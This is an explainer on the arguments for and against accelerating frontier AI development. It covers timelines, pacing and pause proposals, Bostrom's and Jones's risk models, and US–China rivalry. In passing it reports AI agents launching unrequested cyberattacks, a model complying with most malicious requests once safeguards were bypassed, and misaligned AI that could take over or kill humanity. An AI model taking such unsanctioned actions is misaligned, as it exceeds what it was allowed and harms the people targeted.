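# Arguments for and against accelerating frontier AI development

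## What speeding up or slowing down frontier AI means

Frontier AI development means building AI models more capable than any before them. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, released or not. Only a few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States. Since 2023, and far more urgently since summer 2026, those companies, their employees, politicians and outside researchers have disagreed about how fast this work should go. Some want more capable systems sooner, for medicine, economic growth or an advantage over China. Others want companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, and a third group wants them to stop for now.

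"Faster" and "slower" are imprecise terms for AI development. A company can train a model early and release it late, or delay one model and use the spare chips for another. Two people who both favour a slowdown may therefore want to slow quite different things.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, which affects forecasts. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* quotes OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. The route from AGI to superintelligence that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces the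 next, more capable AI. This is more worrying if the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without ending progress. A pause temporarily stops that progress. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to do either "capability restraint" and distinguishes having that ability from using it. Someone can want governments and companies to start developing the ability now while thinking it is too early to use it.

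### Four dates in the life of a model

Training starts when a company commits a large block of chips to a new model. The model is complete when the company has finished improving it and could put it to use. Internal deployment begins when the company's own staff start using it, often to build its successor. Public release comes when customers get access to it. These events usually happen in that order, but different factors lengthen or shorten each gap between them, and most proposals to speed up or slow down development affect only one or two of the gaps.

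The best-known call for a pause targeted the start of training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the request did not cover AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. A company could have complied fully while continuing to refine and sell its existing systems.

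OpenAI pushed back completion dates in the summer of 2026 after a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) launched unrequested cyberattacks, now known as the Hugging Face incident. The company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives figures on a narrower restriction. On August 7, the company confined a model named Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so the total amount of reinforcement learning hardly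 changed.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they have to guess when the company began using it internally. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in February and March 2026 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour and a half at 80 percent success, and that METR judged the internal ones probably reached three to four hours. At 50 percent success, the horizon was about 12 hours for public models and at least 16 for internal ones, but the public figure could have been anywhere from 5 to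 61 hours, so this comparison is much less informative. The 80 percent results suggest that the companies were using noticeably better models than the ones they sold. A rule that only delayed release would not restrict that internal work.

### What sets the speed

The most visible input to frontier AI development is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run models. The other big input is better methods, which let a company get more capability from the same chips. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), overall capability tracks "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods ("compute multipliers"), so the growth rates of the two add.

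Because the gains from better methods and extra chips add together, doubling the pace of overall progress while chips grow as before requires methods to improve more than twice as fast. They must improve three times as fast if they supplied half of past progress, and two and a half times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

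Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Speeding up discovery two- to threefold with no extra chips therefore requires labour to go four to nine times as fast. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra guesses that labour would need to go around ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated that internal models speed up their own work about twelvefold. The two figures are strikingly close, but Cotra's estimate is uncertain because it assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour matters less, the required speed-up is larger.

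After spending months inside Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible reading.

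OpenAI's figures also suggest that AI is speeding up research, but they don't show by how much. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. AI also doesn't account for every jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes the company as saying it is confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. More training compute probably helped too.

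Companies also choose how to use their compute. The same chips can train the next model, run experiments, serve customers or test safeguards, so a lab can slow its capability research without giving up any data centres. OpenAI did some of this between July 20 and August 6, when most of the chips in its Astra-class reinforcement learning runs were used to test safety and security improvements.

Release policy also affects the speed of development through revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that revenue buys more compute, and estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Holding back a product therefore slows a company's future development somewhat, even if the company uses the model internally.

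### What the companies are aiming for

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported at the time. OpenAI now says it has met the first goal, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It still aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explained that this system could set its own research questions. OpenAI adds that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that building useful research tools does not commit it to a rapid version of it.

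Anthropic has set a warning threshold for accelerated AI progress, rather than a target like OpenAI's. Its July 2026 safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November, the company told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks it already has.

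Company heads have offered looser predictions about AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that by 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected very powerful capabilities within two to three years, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expected AGI in three to five. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought superintelligence might be "thousands of days" away. All three have products to sell and investors to persuade, but events over the last year have not made their forecasts look reckless.

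### When forecasters expect it

The most discussed outside forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that models AI progress. Its central milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The takeoff period is the time between AI that automates coding and TED-AI.

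The AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then published its findings on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that these findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that level by that month. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

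The group reached 2027 by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI can automate gives late 2027, while the speed-ups that staff report for themselves give mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's 1.7, and a later date when the runs must also fit a slower rate in May. These estimates support 2027 less strongly than their agreement suggests, because nearly all the inputs come from one company and its staff. The group also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in the modelling. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger very seriously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting.

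A much larger panel gives dates decades later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Participants forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply only about a 40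 percent chance by 2050.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at only one kind of work, and customers don't have to be able to afford it. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. TED-AI has to beat top experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel's requirements for price and commercial sale could add a few years to its date, but not plausibly twenty.

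The remaining disagreement is about how far research can speed itself up and how well skill at research carries over to everything else. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, people who expect long timelines argue that AI does best where success is easy to check, as in code and mathematics, while real jobs involve a lot of context and conflicting feedback. They also doubt that automated researchers could get far without more chips, since the biggest past advances in algorithms needed large increases in hardware to develop and test. Cotra's square root already allows for a mild version of that bottleneck, but a severe version would stall the whole process.

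The panel also answered six months before METR's report. Its median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. One faster-than-expected result does not refute a forecast for 2050, but it is a reason to give the panel's dates less weight now than in May.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of September 2026

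- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute's letter gathers more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The labs keep training.
- **May 2023.** Hundreds of experts, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Utrecht, Joep Meindertsma founds the campaign group PauseAI.
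- **April 2025.** Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, publish a scenario in which AI automates its own research, with one ending for a race and another for a slowdown.
- **October 2025.** A new public statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- **June 2026.** AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
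- **July 2026.** In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.
- **September 12, 2026.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress in capabilities. Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis have endorsed the idea in public, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts.

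### Speed, pacing and stopping

The reaction to September 12 showed the three positions that people now hold. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued for speed on the grounds that a slowdown lets adversaries with no such qualms catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. Others who favour speed care less about rivals than about the patients and workers who would wait longer for the benefits.

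The four company heads endorsed pacing, which means that models keep improving, but no faster than developers can make them safe. None of them had yet said how slow that would be. Senator Bernie Sanders supported stopping, and pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Supporters of a stop disagree about how long it should last and what should end it, and the line between stopping and pacing is not sharp. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, would accept substantial pacing, but would ideally have an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

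## The case for speed from lives saved and economic growth

People who want AI sooner for the sake of patients and workers argue that delay will cause deaths, even though nobody can identify the victims. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that it must come from technology because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create, which would mean that the public loses far more from a slowdown than the companies do. Andreessen does not estimate how many lives AI would save, or weigh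 them against the lives it might end.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that reaches a similar conclusion from physics. An early statement from July 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, begins with the idea that life emerged because matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings. The movement sees a larger and more intelligent civilisation as the continuation of that process. Even if the physics is right, it gives nobody a reason to help the process along, since tumours also grow by capturing energy from their surroundings and that is no reason to help them grow.

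### Deaths during a delay

Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, makes a more careful case. He focuses on people alive today because he thinks nobody can reliably predict longer-term effects. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He reasons that nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing during those ten years, and that faster medical progress might have saved them.

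A simple death count supports both judgements, although his figure of a billion looks too high. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 620 million a decade. With roughly 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. Counting deaths alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

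The break-even point is lower if advanced AI would prevent only some of those deaths. A lag between advanced AI and its cures makes no difference, because delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year. But researchers could still use existing models for medicine during a pause on new frontier models, so a year's pause might delay cures by less than a year.

Barnett expects little from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because cures also depend on factories, supply chains and industries outside medicine. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, for example, because they needed large-scale plants for liquefying helium. He expects much more from general-purpose agents that can do all kinds of work, but he thinks the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, slowing the development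 of dangerous systems would also slow medical progress.

Barnett also believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. Those beliefs matter more to his conclusion than the death toll does. Someone who thought a year of safety work could lower the risk by two percentage points would use the same arithmetic to argue for waiting.

### Bostrom's basic test

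Bostrom, who wrote one of the first books on the dangers of superintelligence, models this trade-off formally. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that is certain to kill the patient if left untreated. He adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose, and in practice he focuses on people alive now.

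People have about 40 years left on average, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises expected remaining life when

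(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97 percent. The threshold is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The test compares launching now with never launching, but developers and governments can also launch later. Bostrom therefore adds safety work, which shrinks the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

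(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk is already below that level, launching at once is best.

Putting numbers into Bostrom's formula gives these delays, in years:

| Starting risk | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
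|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 0.6 |
| 20% | none | none | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | none | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Launch once the risk reaches | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% |

If the risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by 5 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of almost nine years, followed by a launch with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone. Another year of safety work would then lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, and the year's ordinary deaths would cancel out that gain. Waiting gives an expected remaining life of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. The delay is longest when safety work makes moderate progress, because waiting is pointless if the work achieves very little, and the work finishes quickly if it achieves a lot.

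Even if the rest of the model is right, these delays are probably too short. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years but puts too many of the deaths early. The actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the nine-year delay to about 28 years. That is too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, so the best delay would be somewhere between nine and 28 years.

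### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom's next additions to the formula change the best delay in opposite directions. In the same example, with a starting risk of 50 percent and 5 percent progress a year, the best delay rises from 9 years to 15 if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. The centuries of extra life lose most of their value because they are mostly far away, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost in full. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to less than 6 years.

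Many people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by using an estimate from health economics to make each extra year worth slightly less than the one before. With this adjustment, the delay returns to about nine years and the risk at launch to just under a third, so the three changes almost exactly cancel out in this example. No matter how good life became, an immediate launch would be best only if the risk were already below about 52 percent.

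Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worst off should get extra weight. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick can't wait for a safer attempt. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than those in rich countries. Giving these groups extra weight therefore favours an earlier launch.

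Some people think instead that a life is mostly complete by about seventy. On that view, the young have the most to lose, and the best delay is considerably longer. Bostrom suspects that they are imagining extra years of frailty and loneliness. He cites a survey of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

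Bostrom's argument for hurrying on behalf of the worst off depends on their receiving the benefits. A failed launch would kill everyone, rich or poor, but the benefits of a successful one might reach poor countries late or not at all. He does not analyze who would benefit most, which is a serious gap in the argument.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the model so far, safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system, test it in confinement and use it to help. He assumes very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. On those assumptions, the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios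 it is best to speed up the earlier research even though a pause follows, because time spent working with the finished system improves safety more than the same time spent beforehand.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first appears. Developers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Under the best policy, the launch date depends on the results, so developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

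Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress and chose the rates himself. The assumption is plausible because AI already does a good deal of research. But a company with a finished AGI would also have to prevent its theft and keep its own staff from putting it to work too soon. The "berth" also looks much closer than it did when Bostrom wrote. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027, his advice comes close to what supporters of pacing now want.

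Bostrom has a long list of ways in which a pause could backfire:

- A pause that comes too early could look pointless and discredit a later, more useful one.
- Research could move to less careful developers, or into military programmes that have an exemption.
- Chips and better methods could pile up while development stops, creating an overhang that makes later progress sudden and more dangerous.
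- A temporary ban could become permanent, and enforcing it could require an oppressive amount of state control.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these risks, so the list shows only what could go wrong. He finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The pause might be short, though, since the leader may be only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer, but he thinks it would carry more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A strict international ban could avoid secret military work, but it would carry a greater risk of never ending. He also suggests a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

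### How much risk is growth worth?

While Bostrom counts years of life, the economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept to become richer. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Dividing the growth rate by the risk gives ten, and in this model society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio today is about six, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar.

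How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility, and Jones measures it with γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't use the AI at all at either value of γ, since growth divided by risk is then only five. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

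The difference is so large because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With Jones's numbers and γ = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum well-being that consumption could provide. Infinite wealth would add only one-sixth to their current well-being, and ordinary growth would deliver about half of that gain over time anyway.

In his second model, society takes a single gamble on AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average.

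| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from a few percent to more than a quarter, while moving from rapid growth to infinite consumption hardly changes it, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. Andreessen's argument from growth is therefore much weaker than his argument from cures, unless people's appetite for consumption is close to unlimited.

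Later work supports the part about growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a risk of extinction that builds up gradually, and finds that a society whose utility function has a curvature above one should tolerate very little of it, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At or below one, society should tolerate much more, but the acceptable long-run risks are still rather small. Jones points out, however, that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they could reasonably accept gambles that rich people would refuse.

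Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until safety work has made AI less dangerous. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include it. A code error affected the original results, and the corrected results from August 2025 include cases in which some pause is best. So accepting Jones's trade-off doesn't mean AI should be launched as soon as the risk falls below his thresholds.

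### Objections to both models

The case for accepting large risks depends on AI being the only route to much longer lives. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing within a few decades, people could wait for safer AI and still be alive to benefit. Bostrom agrees, writing that it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years if people knew that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. He also calculates how a much lower death rate would change the best delay. Oddly, though he tests many rates of safety progress, he never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence.

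In reply to critics, he says that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. He adds that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early. He thinks that freezing people's bodies for later revival might already work, but very few people want it. These replies explain why he expects little from the alternatives, but in them he doesn't estimate how much longer the best delay would be if one assumed even a modest chance of a breakthrough.

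Bostrom's decision to count only existing people has drawn angrier criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) sees Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Other critics say that living people care about their children, later generations and humanity's survival, all of which a count of their own remaining years ignores.

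Bostrom acknowledges that an old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but young people also have parents and grandparents who can't wait, so he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. That may be true of relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't cover people who haven't been born. He has answered this concern by saying that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations. He has also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but wants to work out its implications because it may be part of a better view.

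Governments neglect the future, but caring less about later generations is very different from not caring whether any exist. Even a little concern can make a much longer wait worthwhile. In the example with a starting risk of 50 percent, suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life for the sake of everyone who might come later. By Bostrom's formula for expected life, they could then wait about 22 years instead of 9, which would halve the risk at launch from 32 percent to 16.

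Philosophers have a more general objection to person-affecting views, the non-identity problem. Suppose parents can have either a child whose life will be barely good or a different child whose life will be wonderful. If they choose the first, they harm nobody, since that child would not otherwise have existed. Some person-affecting views therefore permit the choice, which strikes most people as wrong. According to Elliott, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, philosophers long considered this the most serious objection, but a growing number now accept that the choice is permissible, and others have developed versions of the view that avoid the problem. Elliott argues that a related problem remains. The person-affecting view is reasonable, but philosophers still dispute it, so it is not a neutral basis for a decision made for everyone.

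Both models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people's instincts differ, and that following them could lower the acceptable risk. Critics of Bostrom apply the equivalence in reverse. They argue that his basic test would narrowly allow killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would call acceptable. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, although his abstract describes high catastrophe probabilities as "often worth accepting".

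Death is also the worst outcome in his model. Critics point out that AI could let a few powerful people hold everyone else in permanent servitude, or leave people in some other condition worse than death. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously should accept less risk than his formulas allow.

### Future generations and "astronomical waste"

Counting future generations reverses the conclusion, as Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposes that 10 billion people could live around each of the 10 trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Every second of delay in settling those stars would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives, which seems to be a very strong argument for speed.

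The argument for speed becomes an argument for safety because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would. Bostrom estimates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, since it is worth about 1 percent of the whole future. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible, whenever they occur, should almost always choose the safer path over the faster one.

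The 2003 paper already made an exception for the person-affecting view. People alive now can enjoy the distant future only if they survive long enough to reach it, so someone who cares only about them must weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper works out that exception in detail without withdrawing the earlier argument.

Barnett rejects the argument from astronomical waste, first because long-term effects are hard to predict. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, so he thinks it absurd to demand large sacrifices from living people for the sake of effects over billions of years. This is a good reason to distrust most claims about the distant future. It is a weaker objection to concern about extinction, whose main long-term effect is easy to predict because extinction is permanent.

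Barnett also objects that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid could leave the Earth with no intelligent life, but AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive, build their own civilisation and spread to the stars. If those systems had no experiences, most of the value of that future would disappear. Bostrom once described a possible future without consciousness as a "Disneyland without children". But Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains could produce minds that matter. Even if he is wrong about that, he argues, supporters of delay must show that it would permanently improve the future rather than postpone the same outcome.

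Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would have experiences, or whether their lives would be good if they did, so letting them replace humanity on the assumption that they would have good lives is a gamble. Even if Barnett is right about all of this, AI could still kill the 8 billion people alive now. His case for speed therefore depends on his belief that this is very unlikely and that waiting would do little to prevent it.

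## The case for speed from rivalry with China

Unlike Barnett, people who worry about China can accept that AI is dangerous and that safety work needs more time, and still oppose an American slowdown because they expect China to use the time to catch up. They think a slowdown would change who builds the most powerful AI but have little effect on when it arrives.

### The argument step by step

1. Companies will soon be able to build AGI, which could speed up scientific research and weapons design.
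2. The first country to control it will gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep it. The term means a lead large enough for what Bostrom, in 2014, called "complete world domination".
3. An authoritarian state could use that advantage to spread repression and make its own rule permanent.
4. Such a state will not wait for its rivals.

One argument for speed is that a democracy that slows down hands the lead to a less trustworthy power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs a similar argument before attacking it. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced American policymakers, warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

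If the four steps are right, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

### The argument in Washington

President Trump summed up this case on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, when he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said that guardrails were possible, but that the people asking for them were raising things that "won't happen". The next day he called the fears "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

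House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", but said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). David Sacks took a similar position. He told the companies that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and pointed out that AI companies could face huge liability claims after a serious cyberattack.

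Johnson and Sacks can't easily hold both positions. If the leading American companies slowed down voluntarily, the country would lose as much of its lead as if Congress had forced them to. Their statements make more sense as an argument against regulation than for speed. The administration has also accepted some delay for security. Garekar notes that in June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

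### Anthropic's milder version

Anthropic makes a more moderate argument in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. It wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, but it cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest that one side will eventually win for good. It expects a continuing contest in which the countries with the best and most widely used AI shape the rules for everyone.

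Anthropic mainly fears automated repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforce orders, and capable AI could remove that limit. It also expects new military capabilities to reach the field within weeks. If a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, the Chinese government would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure.

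Anthropic also argues that a close race between two countries harms safety, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to impose rules. Chinese developers also publish less about safety, and only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had released any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

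This is an argument for a bigger lead, which the United States can also get by slowing China down. Most of Anthropic's recommendations would do that, including tighter controls on chips and an end to unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. The paper is therefore quite consistent with Amodei's call for pacing four months later, since a country with a two-year lead can give up some of it to work on safety. The recommendations also suit Anthropic's commercial interests, because they would hurt its cheaper competitors.

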